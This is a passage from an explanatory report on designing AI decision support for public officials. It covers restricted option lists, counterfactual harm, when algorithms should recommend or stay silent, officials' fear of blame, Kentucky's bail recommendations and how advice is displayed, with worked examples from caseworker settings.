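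Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, extended strict lists from labels to actions. In their game, 1,600 people tried to stop a forest wildfire by choosing which burning square to put out each turn. An AI agent scored the squares, and players could choose only those whose scores were close enough to the best. With the most effective cutoff, players did about 30 percent better than people playing alone and 2.3 percent better than the agent.

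The second figure is small but notable because the agent was much better than people playing alone. In the older experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, adding a person to a better AI usually made the results worse. Strict lists may avoid this by letting people correct small mistakes without letting them make large ones. But the researchers call the game a toy task, and it had a clear score that everyone accepted.

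### Better lists and more officials

Conformal lists always keep the most likely answers, but these may not be the answers that help people most. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers, A, B and C, whose probabilities are 40, 35 and 25 percent. When A is right, the expert picks at random. When B or C is right, the expert sometimes confuses it with A, but never confuses B with C. The best list leaves out A, even though it is the most likely answer. With only B and C to choose from, the expert is right whenever either is correct, which is 60 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent with all three options.

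De Toni and colleagues prove that finding the best list is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large problem. Their faster method, which adds one answer at a time, did better than conformal prediction in simulations.

The example should worry a public agency because everyone whose right answer is A, the largest group, is now certain to get a wrong decision. With all three options, a third of them would have got the right one. An agency that maximises average accuracy can thus make wrong decisions for a whole category of people without anyone having chosen that outcome.

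Having several officials choose from the same list might catch more mistakes. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025) proposes a method that chooses whose answers to count in each case, using each expert's record of past mistakes. In simulations based on people's real answers about images, the method did better than choosing experts at random. But it assumes that experts err independently, which is doubtful for colleagues who had the same training. It also excludes anyone whose first answer is not on the list, and in a council that could be the one caseworker who noticed what the model had missed.

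### Harm to people whom an unaided official would have got right

A list can raise accuracy overall and still make some people worse off. Suppose the council tests its lists on 1,000 applicants. Caseworkers choose the right category for 700 of them without a list and for 800 with a strict list. But the strict list omits the right category for 100 applicants, including 60 whom the caseworkers would have got right without it. The net gain of 100 correct decisions therefore consists of 160 corrected errors minus 60 new ones.

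A list of options causes counterfactual harm when an official who would have chosen correctly without it chooses wrongly with it. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) shows how an agency can limit this harm before launch. Officials first decide a sample of cases without lists. The agency then counts how often an official chose the right answer but the list would have left it out, and makes the lists long enough to keep that share below a chosen limit. The calculation assumes that shortening a list never turns an official's right choice into a wrong one if the right answer is still on it. Nobody can check this for an individual decision, although an experiment can test whether it holds on average.

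Straitouri and colleagues found that every setting that removed options caused some harm, using the answers about blurred images. The most accurate settings caused harm above a limit of 1 percent. The limit is again an average, so the harm could fall mainly on one group. It also counts all errors equally, whereas a council might well think it worse to deny someone residential care than to offer too many visits.

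### Decisions without an agreed right answer

Often nobody can establish the right support category the way they can establish the right label for an image of a bear. If the council treats past decisions as the correct answers, the only guarantee is that nine in ten lists will contain the category an earlier caseworker would have picked. A strict list could then stop a new caseworker from correcting an old habit, such as giving too little support to people living with relatives.

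Hullman and colleagues add that a list does not show which answer is more credible. The caseworker would see weekly and daily visits side by side, without knowing that the model gave one twice the probability of the other. They also warn against judging decisions by their outcomes, because a reasonable decision can turn out badly.

*Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) describes an alternative method, which predicts a range of likely outcomes for each option. A cautious official would choose the option with the best worst case. For the council, the outcome might be the number of days an applicant spends in hospital over the next year. The council would still have to decide which outcome matters, and would need to know how similar people had fared with different kinds of support.

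A strict list raises a more basic legal problem, because public bodies generally may not fetter a discretion that the law gives them. An official who cannot choose the answer that the law requires may therefore be acting unlawfully. At a 90 percent rate, the council knows in advance that a strict list will rule out the right category for up to 100 of every 1,000 applicants. When a list has only one category, the official has no choice. Software can more safely remove options that the law excludes, such as a category reserved for children when the applicant is 45.

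### An exit and what it costs

The council could add an exit, such as a button marked "another category" that opens the full set of five. In the example of 1,000 applicants, suppose that caseworkers use the exit to rescue 40 of the 100 whose right category is missing. They also use it by mistake in 60 cases in which they would otherwise have chosen correctly from the list:

| Arrangement | Correct decisions where the list has the right category (900 cases) | Correct decisions where it does not (100 cases) | Total correct |
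|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 640 | 60 | 700 |
| Strict list | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| List with an exit | 740 | 40 | 780 |

In this example, letting caseworkers leave the list results in 20 fewer correct decisions. If they left it by mistake only 20 times, there would be 20 more correct decisions instead. The blurred images gave people little basis for knowing when to leave the list, so a council can't tell from the study which result to expect. It could find out by having caseworkers decide test cases with the files and conversations they would normally have.

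An exit may be worth having even if it lowers overall accuracy. Under the strict list, 100 applicants cannot get the right category from any caseworker, however strong their evidence. The exit lets caseworkers choose the right category for any applicant, which is a good reason to accept some loss of accuracy in decisions that involve legal discretion.

A strict list also has drawbacks for staff. In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) asked 274 people to rescue a delivery drone in ten simulated emergencies, with one, two, four or six actions available. Those with only one action felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful than those with more, and the effect grew over time. They made more correct decisions, but only because the available action was always the right one. Faas and colleagues also cite a case study of loan officers who manipulated the data they entered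 into an AI system to regain influence over its decisions. A caseworker with no official way to choose an option outside the list might do the same, and the false entries could end up in the data for the next model.

Another approach is to ask the official first. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a person proposes one or more answers, and a program may then remove some and add others. The program uses one cutoff for the person's proposals and another for everything else. If a caseworker proposes supported housing for the applicant in the first table, and the cutoffs are 0.95 for proposals and 0.60 for other categories, the final list contains supported housing and weekly visits. The agency can limit how often the program removes a correct proposal, though again only on average. In tests on images, medical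 texts and numerical predictions, suitable settings gave lists that were shorter than those from the person or the model alone, contained the right answer more often, or both. The tests measured the quality of the lists, but not the quality of decisions people made from them.

Caseworkers may also change what they propose once they learn how the program responds, which would make the original cutoffs unreliable. Noorani and colleagues have a version that adjusts the cutoffs after each case, but it needs the right answer each time, which a council may never learn. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) finds that setting the cutoffs in advance is no longer feasible if the person and program exchange several proposals within one case. A council that wants to set the cutoffs before launch should therefore allow only one exchange per case and check them regularly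 against cases that caseworkers decide in full.

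## Deciding when the algorithm recommends and when it says nothing

A short list doesn't help a benefits caseworker who can only pay a claim or investigate it. But the office can still choose whether the algorithm recommends paying each claim, recommends investigating it, or says nothing. The obvious rule, recommending whatever the algorithm would do if it decided alone, can produce worse decisions than giving the caseworker no recommendation.

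Suppose 100 claims each have a score of 25 percent, and 25 of them are incorrect. The office considers missing an incorrect claim four times as bad as investigating a correct one. Its threshold is therefore 20 percent, and the algorithm would recommend investigating all 100. Caseworkers can read letters and documents that the algorithm lacks. Without a recommendation, they would investigate 40 claims that look doubtful, 16 of them incorrect, and pay 60 that look sound, nine of them incorrect.

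| Arrangement | Correct claims delayed | Incorrect claims paid | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay all 100 claims | 0 | 25 | 100 |
| Investigate all 100 claims | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| Caseworkers decide without a recommendation | 24 | 9 | 60 |

The algorithm's prediction is accurate, and if it decided alone, investigating every claim would be the best choice. But recommending investigation adds nothing for the 40 doubtful claims, which caseworkers would investigate anyway, and it can do harm for the other 60. Only 15 percent of those 60 are incorrect, which is below the threshold for investigating. Caseworkers who followed the recommendation would catch nine more incorrect claims and delay 51 more correct ones.

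### Potential decisions and compliance

In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (2024, revised November 2026), McLaughlin and Spiess offer a general way to analyse this problem. They borrow it from the statistics of trials in which people do not always take the treatment they are assigned. Similarly, an agency assigns a recommendation, but an official makes the decision.

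Each claim has three potential decisions: what the caseworker would do after a recommendation to pay, after a recommendation to investigate, and with no recommendation. The office only ever observes one of them. Two options in three situations give eight possible patterns, including some odd ones in which the caseworker does the opposite of every recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess rule out the odd patterns by assuming that a recommendation can only move people towards the recommended action. Four patterns remain:

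| Caseworker's response | If the system recommends "pay" | If it recommends nothing | If it recommends "investigate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the recommendation | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| Ignores the recommendation | Investigate | Investigate | Investigate |
| Complies | Pay | Pay | Investigate |
| Complies | Pay | Investigate | Investigate |

Two facts are enough to describe what a caseworker will do with a claim. The active decision is the choice the caseworker would make without a recommendation, and compliance is whether they would follow a recommendation. The same caseworker may comply on one claim and ignore the recommendation on the next because an employer's letter settles the matter.

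McLaughlin and Spiess then split the value of a recommendation rule into two parts. The triage effect is the result the office would get if caseworkers followed every recommendation and otherwise decided as they did before they had the system. The response effect is how much their actual behaviour improves or worsens that result, including overrides and any change in how carefully they decide when no recommendation appears. The office can estimate the triage effect from past decisions and outcomes if the outcomes are complete, but it cannot know the response effect until caseworkers work with the rule.

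#### Only changed decisions count

Let *R* be the recommendation and *A* the active decision, where *A* is 1 for "investigate" and 0 for "pay". Let *C* be 1 if the caseworker complies and 0 if not. Let *τ* be the benefit of investigating a claim instead of paying it, which is 4 for an incorrect claim and −1 for a correct one. The average value of a rule is then:

E[value of A] + E[τ(1 − A)C if R = investigate] − E[τAC if R = pay]

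Each bracket is an average over all claims, and a claim counts as zero if the condition after "if" is false. For a given claim, the second term is also zero if the caseworker would have investigated anyway (*A* = 1) or ignores the recommendation (*C* = 0). A recommendation to investigate therefore gains or loses value only when it moves a claim from payment to investigation.

In the example, the office needs to know which of the 60 sound-looking claims caseworkers would handle differently because of the recommendation. Suppose they comply on 20 of them. If six of those 20 are incorrect, the recommendation prevents a cost of 24 from missed claims and causes 14 needless delays, so the total cost falls from 60 to 50. If only three are incorrect, it prevents a cost of 12 and causes 17 needless delays, so the total rises to 65. The score, the recommendation and the number of claims on which caseworkers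 comply are the same in both cases.

The obvious rule is best if officials always follow the algorithm's recommendations and have no information that the algorithm lacks, but an agency would then have little reason to employ them as decision-makers.

### A hiring game with five arrangements

McLaughlin and Spiess tested these ideas in an online experiment. Participants decided whether to hire each of 25 imaginary applicants. They knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. All the engineering applicants were good hires, as were 60 percent of those for sales and 40 percent of those for communications. The two kinds of information were equally useful, because someone who used either one perfectly would be right 76 percent of the time.

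People began 1,675 surveys, and about 35 percent of them failed an opening test of whether they understood the game. The 1,083 who finished received $2.04 and could win another $2 if one of their decisions, picked at random, was correct. They did not learn during the game whether they were right. About 120 made their decisions unaided, and about 240 worked with each of four recommendation rules:

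| Rule | Type A | Types B and C | Type D | Type E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Don't hire | Hire | Hire | Hire |
| Complementary | Don't hire | Hire | Hire | Don't hire |
| Triage | Don't hire | Nothing | Hire | Hire |
| Complementary triage | Don't hire | Nothing | Hire | Don't hire |

The predictive and complementary rules differ only for type E. Three of the five type E applicants were good, so the predictive rule recommended hiring everyone of that type. But two of those three were engineers, whom participants already knew to be good. Only one of the three non-engineers was good, so the complementary rule recommended against hiring anyone of type E, in the expectation that participants would ignore it for the engineers.

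The next table compares what participants achieved with what they would have achieved by following every recommendation. The second figure is calculated from the paper's data. For the two triage rules, it also relies on the assumption that participants without a recommendation would have decided as the unaided group did.

| Rule | Correct if participants had always followed it | Correct in the experiment | Decisions against the recommendation |
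|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | – | 69.5% | – |
| Predictive | 76% | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Complementary | 72% | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| Triage | 75% | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Complementary triage | 71% | 80.1% | 28.2% |

On its own, the complementary rule was less accurate than the predictive rule, but it led to the most correct decisions because its response effect added almost ten percentage points. With the predictive rule, participants' good and bad overrides roughly cancelled out, so they did no better than the 76 percent the algorithm could have achieved without them. With the other three rules, participants did better than both unaided participants and the algorithm alone.

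The small gap between the complementary rule and complementary triage could be due to chance. In theory, complementary triage should have been clearly better, since a perfectly rational participant using it would have made only one mistake in 25 decisions. McLaughlin and Spiess suspect that people make worse decisions when a rule is complicated.

#### Would trained officials respond in the same way?

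Participants had advantages that few officials have. They could see a chart of the whole applicant pool and an on-screen explanation of which recommendation went with each personality type. They also knew for certain when to ignore the algorithm, because every engineer was good. A reassuring letter from an employer gives a caseworker some evidence for ignoring the algorithm, but not that certainty.

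Even so, 376 of the 961 participants who received recommendations wrongly answered at least one question about how their algorithm worked. The differences between the rules were larger among participants who understood their algorithm. Among the rest, most of the differences were too uncertain to support a conclusion. An agency could train its staff better than an online survey can, so the experiment may understate what officials would achieve in this respect.

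Training does not ensure that officials will override the right recommendations, however. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American bail judges and found that 90 percent did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. A complementary rule would be dangerous with such judges, because it deliberately gives bad advice about some cases, like the type E engineers, and relies on the official to reject it. The call workers in Allegheny County were better suited to such a rule, but only for cases where the score was too low, because they often noticed danger that a faulty score had missed. An agency should therefore find out when its own officials follow recommendations before it adopts a complementary rule.

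### When officials fear blame

Officials may also follow a recommendation they believe is wrong because they fear blame. If a caseworker pays a claim against the system's advice and the payment turns out to be a mistake, a supervisor may ask why. The same mistake attracts less attention if the system recommended payment. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, an earlier paper by McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), models this fear as an extra penalty for the official.

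Let *p* be the caseworker's own estimate of the risk, after reading the file and seeing the recommendation. As before, *a* is the cost of a needless investigation and *b* the cost of paying an incorrect claim. Let *d* be the additional blame for paying an incorrect claim when the system recommended an investigation. The caseworker then compares two expected costs:

Investigating: a(1 − p)

Paying against the recommendation: (b + d)p

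Paying is cheaper for the caseworker only if:

p < a/(a + b + d)

Without blame, *a* = 1 and *b* = 4 give a limit of 1/5, so the caseworker will pay any claim with a risk below 20 percent, as the office wants. With a blame cost of 5, the limit falls to 1/(1 + 4 + 5), or 10 percent. If the algorithm recommends investigating a claim with a risk between 10 and 20 percent, the caseworker will now investigate it, although the office would rather pay it.

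The 60 sound-looking claims in the first example fall into this range. Caseworkers put the risk of each claim at 15 percent. The expected cost to the office is 0.60 for paying a claim and 0.85 for investigating it. For a caseworker who fears blame, the expected cost of paying is 1.35. So caseworkers investigate all 60, and the total cost rises from 60 to 75, even though they have drawn the right conclusion from the letters.

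Conversely, supervisors could criticise a needless investigation more harshly when the system had recommended payment. McLaughlin and Spiess expect this effect to be weaker in many jobs. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test may have to answer to an insurer but is unlikely to face a malpractice suit, and if a judge jails someone who would have behaved well if released, nobody finds out.

They also give a psychological reason, which applies even without a supervisor. People tend to feel losses from a reference point more strongly than gains, and a recommendation can serve as that point. If a mistake feels twice as bad when it goes against the recommendation, then *d* equals *b*, and the limit in the benefits office falls to 1/9, or about 11 percent.

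Greater fear of blame can only make officials follow the recommendations more and make the results worse for the agency. In some settings any recommendation is worse than none, whereas without blame, officials who interpret a recommendation correctly can only gain from it. The conclusion that fear of blame can only worsen results assumes that the agency and its officials weigh the basic errors in the same way. If caseworkers cared too little about delays or wrongful payments, some pressure to comply might improve their decisions.

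#### Recommending less often

The office could respond by recommending "investigate" less often, raising the cutoff slightly above the level that would be best if nobody feared blame. Near that level, a small change loses very little information. But the caseworker no longer fears blame on the claims that lose the recommendation, and can act on the evidence again. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that raising the cutoff is the right change under some conditions on how the information fits together, as long as the fear of blame is not too strong.

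Even without blame, the best cutoff for a recommendation can differ from the best cutoff for a decision. In the simplest example, the algorithm and the official each receive a number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the outcome is bad if the two numbers add up to at least 1. If missing a bad outcome is four times as bad as unnecessary caution, an algorithm acting alone should take the cautious option whenever its number exceeds 0.2. But an algorithm advising an official should recommend caution only above 0.5, because splitting its cases evenly gives the official more information, and the official can account for one error being worse than the other.

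#### Staying silent in doubtful cases

A third option is to give no recommendation when the score is neither high nor low. This helps because a caseworker who knows the rule can infer that the score is middling, and has no advice to go against. If the office gives no recommendation for the 100 claims that score 25 percent, caseworkers investigate 40 and pay 60, which brings the cost back to 60.

In the example with two numbers, the best rule without blame makes no recommendation when the algorithm's number is between one third and two thirds. If officials fear blame for ignoring a cautious recommendation, both cutoffs rise, so the algorithm gives cautious recommendations in fewer cases. McLaughlin and Spiess also prove that, if silence carries no blame, some rule with a silent option always does at least as well as the official alone or the algorithm alone, whichever is better.

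Many systems show a score instead of a recommendation, but officials may treat a high score as advice. If they do, an agency can hide the scores in the doubtful range. Officials then no longer know whether a hidden score was slightly above or slightly below the threshold. For officials who do not fear blame, losing that information would make decisions worse.

### What a recommendation did to Kentucky's judges

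These results come from a mathematical model, but a change in Kentucky's bail law provides evidence that recommendations matter in themselves. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Throughout that period, the state used the same checklist to estimate the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. It gave each defendant 0 to 24 points, with 0 to 5 meaning low risk, 6 to 13 moderate risk and 14 or more high risk. A pretrial officer could tell the judge the risk level by telephone, and the judge then set bail within a few minutes.

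In June 2011 a new law added a recommendation that judges release defendants at low or moderate risk without requiring money. There was no recommendation for defendants at high risk. A judge could depart from the advice by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

After the law, the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants released without a money requirement rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants, from 31 percent. This share would have changed little if judges used recommendations only as information about risk, because they could already learn the risk level. Albright also compared defendants with risk scores just below 14 with those just above. The gap in lenient decisions was 6.5 percentage points before the law and 12.7 after it. The difference of 6.2 percentage points is an increase of about 40 percent in lenient decisions for these borderline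 cases.

The law also made judges consider the risk level, which some might previously have ignored. Albright estimates that judges had used it in about 80 percent of cases before the change. After allowing for this, she concludes that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 points for people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors, even though judges could have learned hardly anything new about them from a risk level.

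Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging for judges, who could point to the state's advice if a released defendant committed a crime. The data fit this explanation but do not prove it, since judges may also have followed the recommendation because it came from the legislature, or because they wanted to avoid giving a reason for departing from it. The figures show that judges changed their decisions, but not whether those decisions improved.

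Her account also differs slightly from McLaughlin and Spiess's blame model, because Albright describes protection for following advice rather than a penalty for going against it. A benefits office could use this protection if its caseworkers investigate too many low-risk claims because they worry about paying the wrong person. A recommendation to pay would help protect them from blame for a mistake.

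Because recommendations have this power, the cutoff is a policy decision. About 90 percent of Kentucky's defendants fell below 14 points, but judges had been releasing only about a third of defendants without a money requirement. A recommendation that matched the judges' existing practice would have applied only to people with fewer than 4 points. Albright also cites Hausman's research on US immigration detention, where release rates fell by half after the government removed release recommendations. But the algorithm's predictions changed at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the fall was due to removing the recommendations.

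### How silence affects later advice

When an algorithm makes no recommendation on one claim, caseworkers may treat its recommendation on the next claim differently. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions. One group received AI advice every time. The other group had learned that the AI would advise only when its input seemed beneficial, and twice saw the message "No advice available." Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's suggestion on those two.

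Silence raised acceptance from 38.2 to 53.3 percent among the 30 percent who rated their own financial skills highest. Acceptance fell from 73.4 to 68.1 percent among the rest, a drop that could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that confident people find it tiring to keep comparing advice with their own judgement, and that silence lets them rest.

Experienced officials probably resemble the confident group more, but the participants were members of the public who rated their own confidence. When the AI stayed silent for one group, it advised the other to choose a second good option, even if the person had already picked a good one. Some of the confident participants may therefore have been reacting to needless contradiction. The AI's advice was also always sound, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether silence would make officials more likely to accept bad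 advice.

### Learning from officials' mistakes

To choose a rule, an agency needs some idea of how officials will respond. If it has only past decisions made without the system, McLaughlin and Spiess propose looking for officials' mistakes. For each type of claim, the benefits office would ask two questions:

- Of the claims that caseworkers paid, were at least 20 percent incorrect? If so, recommend investigating.
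- Of the claims that caseworkers investigated, were at least 80 percent correct? If so, recommend paying.

The two figures are a/(a + b) and b/(a + b). If neither answer is yes, the system gives no recommendation. If both answers are yes, it gives the recommendation with the larger expected gain. For the 100 claims in the example, caseworkers paid 60, of which 15 percent were incorrect, and investigated 40, of which 60 percent were correct. The system should therefore give no recommendation, although an algorithm that used only the average risk of 25 percent would recommend investigating.

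This cautious rule gives the best worst-case result if officials are at least as likely to comply when they would have been wrong as when they would have been right, and if the system does not make their active decisions worse.

An agency that knows more about compliance can change the cutoffs. Let *κ* be the probability that officials comply when they would otherwise make a mistake, divided by the probability that they comply when they would otherwise be right. The office should recommend investigating if the share of incorrect claims among those paid is at least a/(κb + a). With *κ* = 2, this cutoff is 1/9, or 11 percent, so the 15 percent in the example is now enough to justify a recommendation. With *κ* = 0.5, the cutoff is 33 percent, and the office should recommend less often.

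Unfortunately, past decisions do not reveal *κ*. When McLaughlin and Spiess applied the method to the unaided group in their hiring game, the lowest values of *κ* produced a rule with only one recommendation, to hire type D. With *κ* near 1, the rule also recommended hiring types B, C and E but gave no recommendation for type A. At somewhat higher values, it also recommended against hiring type A, which made it the predictive rule. At high values, it recommended against hiring both A and E, which made it the complementary rule. McLaughlin and Spiess could not have determined from the unaided group's data which rule would work best.

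### Randomising recommendations

An agency can run an experiment to learn how often caseworkers follow recommendations and how that affects outcomes. It can randomly assign different rules to similar claims, compare the outcomes, and keep the rule that worked best for each type of claim. The comparison has to include claims in which caseworkers ignored the recommendation, because a rule's effect depends partly on whether caseworkers follow it.

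The hiring game exposed a weakness in this approach. McLaughlin and Spiess chose the best-performing recommendation for each personality type, which produced the triage rule. Yet participants had decided correctly 78.8 percent of the time with that rule and 81.6 percent with the complementary rule. The method assumes that people respond to a recommendation in the same way whatever the rest of the rule looks like. But a caseworker who sees "investigate" on every second claim may take it less seriously than one who sees it twice a week. An agency should therefore test the final rule as a whole, even if it has tested each part.

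*Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method for deciding when to show people an algorithm's output. For each type of case, the method estimates how often people err without the output and how often they err with it. The value of showing the output is the first rate minus the second. If the agency can show the output in only a limited share of cases, it should choose those with the highest value, and never those where the value is negative. To make the estimates, the researchers needed cases that some people had decided with the output and others without it.

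In a test on existing data about spotting fraudulent emails, people were right about 79 percent of the time without advice and 76 percent with advice on every email. When the method showed advice only on the roughly 30 percent of emails where it seemed most valuable, accuracy rose to about 81 percent. A simpler rule, which showed advice when the model was least certain of the answer, never beat showing none. That rule picks out hard cases, which are not necessarily the ones where advice will help.

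In two new studies with 545 people, Giacchetta and colleagues compared this method with letting participants request help themselves. On blurred images, where the help was a short list of possible answers, accuracy was 80 percent with the method and 77 percent when participants requested help. On emails there was no clear difference, possibly because people followed advice 96 percent of the time when they had asked for it but only 85 percent when they hadn't. A rule that advises at the right moment can still fail if officials resent the interruption.

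### Missing outcomes and the meaning of silence

All these methods require data on which decisions were mistakes, but the benefits office has findings only on the claims it investigated. It therefore could not answer the first of the two questions about mistakes. Randomising recommendations does not solve this problem by itself, because caseworkers still decide which claims to investigate. The office would also have to investigate a random sample of the claims it would otherwise pay.

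Courts can see when a released defendant commits a crime, but not how a jailed defendant would have behaved. An article from the Minneapolis Fed, where Albright works, notes that this imbalance may make decision-makers harsher. An algorithm that learned only from visible mistakes would make them harsher still.

Withholding a recommendation is also less neutral than it appears in the models. If the office recommends only investigations, caseworkers will soon learn that a claim without a recommendation has a low score, and may treat that as advice to pay. In Kentucky, the absence of a recommendation meant high risk. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that officials may still fear blame when a withheld score signals an especially high or low risk. If everyone understands a missing recommendation as a warning, a caseworker who pays the claim is no better protected from blame than one who overrides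 a recommendation.

The office can limit this by giving recommendations at both ends of the scale and none in the middle. It could also withhold recommendations from a random sample of clear claims. Caseworkers could then infer less from silence, and the office would gain the unaided decisions it needs to estimate the value of its advice. But silence would also be a weaker warning that a claim is doubtful, and some clear claims would go without a recommendation that might have prevented a mistake.

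## What officials see and in what order

Once the benefits office decides to show caseworkers something about a claim, it has to choose what appears on the screen and when. Suppose a claim scores 25 percent, slightly above the threshold. The office could present it in several ways:

| Display | What the caseworker sees | What the caseworker still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | "Investigate" | Whether the algorithm missed something |
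| Score | 25 percent | Whether that risk justifies a delay |
| Range | 10 to 45 percent | What to do when the range includes the threshold |
| Facts | Another claimant has handed in the same lease | How much this matters |
| Summary | Half a page about a 40-page file | What the summary leaves out |

### Scores, ranges and reasons

A bare recommendation is the quickest to read, but it gives the caseworker nothing to check. In Kentucky, recommendations changed bail decisions even though judges could already learn the risk level. A score leaves the caseworker freer to choose what to do, and a range also shows how precise the score is. If the range is 22 to 28 percent, a caseworker who accepts the office's threshold would make the same decision with a more precise score, but if it is 10 to 45 percent, it makes sense to phone the employer before deciding.

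Evidence that such displays help is only modest. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in online shopping, cites a house-price estimation experiment in which people were better at judging how far to trust a model when they saw its confidence. But in the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, showing people neither the AI's confidence nor an explanation made a significant difference on average. A caseworker may know that a score is unreliable but have no better information to use.

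Agencies often add an explanation, hoping officials will notice bad reasoning. This can work if the official has something to compare the explanation with. A caseworker can check "income halved in March" against the March payslip, whereas "income pattern: high importance" only makes the score look well founded. Even a perfect explanation covers only the facts the algorithm used, so it cannot mention an employer's letter that isn't in the data. How people use an explanation may matter more than whether they get one. *First Impressions* also cites a diabetes-prediction experiment in which explanations with guided reflection improved accuracy and reduced overreliance on wrong advice.

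An agency can also show officials a separate verdict for each input. If an algorithm reads both a claim form and a scanned lease, the caseworker could see that the form looks fine and the lease does not. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tests this kind of display on German market listings. It counts separately how often people follow correct advice, reject correct advice, follow wrong advice and reject wrong advice. An agency needs all four counts to judge any display, because a design that makes people more sceptical may also make them reject correct advice.

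### Recording a view before seeing the advice

A caseworker who sees the algorithm's answer first may read the file looking for support for it. If caseworkers have to record a view before the answer appears, that view can't depend on the algorithm. The office also learns which decisions the advice changed. Without the recorded views, it could only estimate this by comparing caseworkers who had advice with others who did not.

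Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this arrangement and two others with 199 people, who chose which ingredient to replace to cut a meal's carbohydrates. Some participants chose before they saw the AI's suggestion. Others had to wait for it or click to request it. Buçinca and colleagues call these designs cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt quick judgement and push people to think. The designs reduced overreliance more than explanations that appeared straight away. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and people who enjoy demanding thought benefited more than others, whereas a public agency has to design for all its staff.

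Less overreliance does not always mean better decisions. Suppose that with an ordinary display, caseworkers follow 90 percent of right recommendations and 70 percent of wrong ones. With a forcing step they follow 80 percent and 40 percent. The result for 100 claims depends on how good the algorithm is:

| Right recommendations | Correct decisions with ordinary display | Correct decisions with forcing step |
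|---|---|---|
| 60 | 66 | 72 |
| 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 90 | 84 | 78 |

The forcing step reduces overreliance equally in all three rows, but it improves decisions only when the algorithm is right less than three-quarters of the time. An agency that replaces a weak model with a much better one should therefore retest its forcing steps.

A recorded view can also be hard to give up. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered reasoning puzzles, then saw an AI's answer and finally its explanation. In the 206 cases, from 27 people, where the first answer differed from the AI's, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale went with 42 percent lower odds of switching to the AI's answer. If people switched in half the cases at one confidence level, they would switch in about 37 percent of cases one point higher. The analysis accounted for whether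 the person and the AI were right, so confident people did not keep their answers merely because they were right more often. The sample is small, and the researchers did not plan this analysis in advance.

Researchers call the sequence of prediction, advice and final decision a judge-advisor system. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses this system to study advice from several AIs. It also has participants identify the features that the AI's explanation highlighted, a check that an agency could copy. This shows that they read the explanation, but it doesn't test whether they questioned it.

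*Beyond AI advice* (2026) favours keeping the two judgements apart and combining them afterwards, and reports that this improves accuracy. The benefits office could do this by sending only disagreements to a second caseworker. Suppose caseworkers and the algorithm each get 10 percent of 1,000 claims wrong, independently of each other. They would agree on 820 claims, ten of them wrongly, and disagree on 180. A second caseworker with the same error rate would read those 180 and get 18 wrong, so total errors would fall from 100 to 28. The gain would be smaller in a real office, because the caseworkers and the algorithm use many of the same records and would share some mistakes.

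### Evidence for and against the official's own answer

In most of these designs, the algorithm still proposes an answer. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) suggests starting from the official's own hypothesis, which he calls evaluative AI. A caseworker who thinks a claim is correct would ask the system for evidence for and against that view, and could then do the same for the opposite view. The system may rule out unlikely answers or suggest new ones, but it need not recommend any. Miller expects people to rely on the evidence because they choose which possibilities to explore and when.

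Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a display using a measure called weight of evidence. For a hypothesis *h* and a piece of evidence *e*, the standard formula is:

weight = log [P(e | h) / P(e | not h)]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose a lease shared by two unrelated claimants is 20 times as common among incorrect claims as among correct ones, while a particular kind of employer's letter is six times as common among correct claims. If one claim in ten is incorrect, the odds that a claim is incorrect start at 1 to 9. For a claim with both pieces of evidence, multiplying by 20 and dividing by 6 gives odds of about 0.37, or a risk of 27 percent. This assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent among correct claims and among incorrect ones. A caseworker who sees only that one item supports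 the claim and the other counts against it might think they cancel out and pay, although the risk is above the office's threshold.

In behavioural experiments by Le and colleagues, people who saw evidence for and against hypotheses were more accurate, and relied on the system less, than people who received either recommendations or explanations alone. They were also slightly more likely than the recommendation group to reject help they should have used. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement in decisions, and its participants engaged little with the evidence. Showing officials evidence for and against is promising, but the results are too mixed to justify adopting it without a trial. It takes more effort than using a recommendation, and it cannot help officials who don't read the evidence.

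### How a summary steers without recommending

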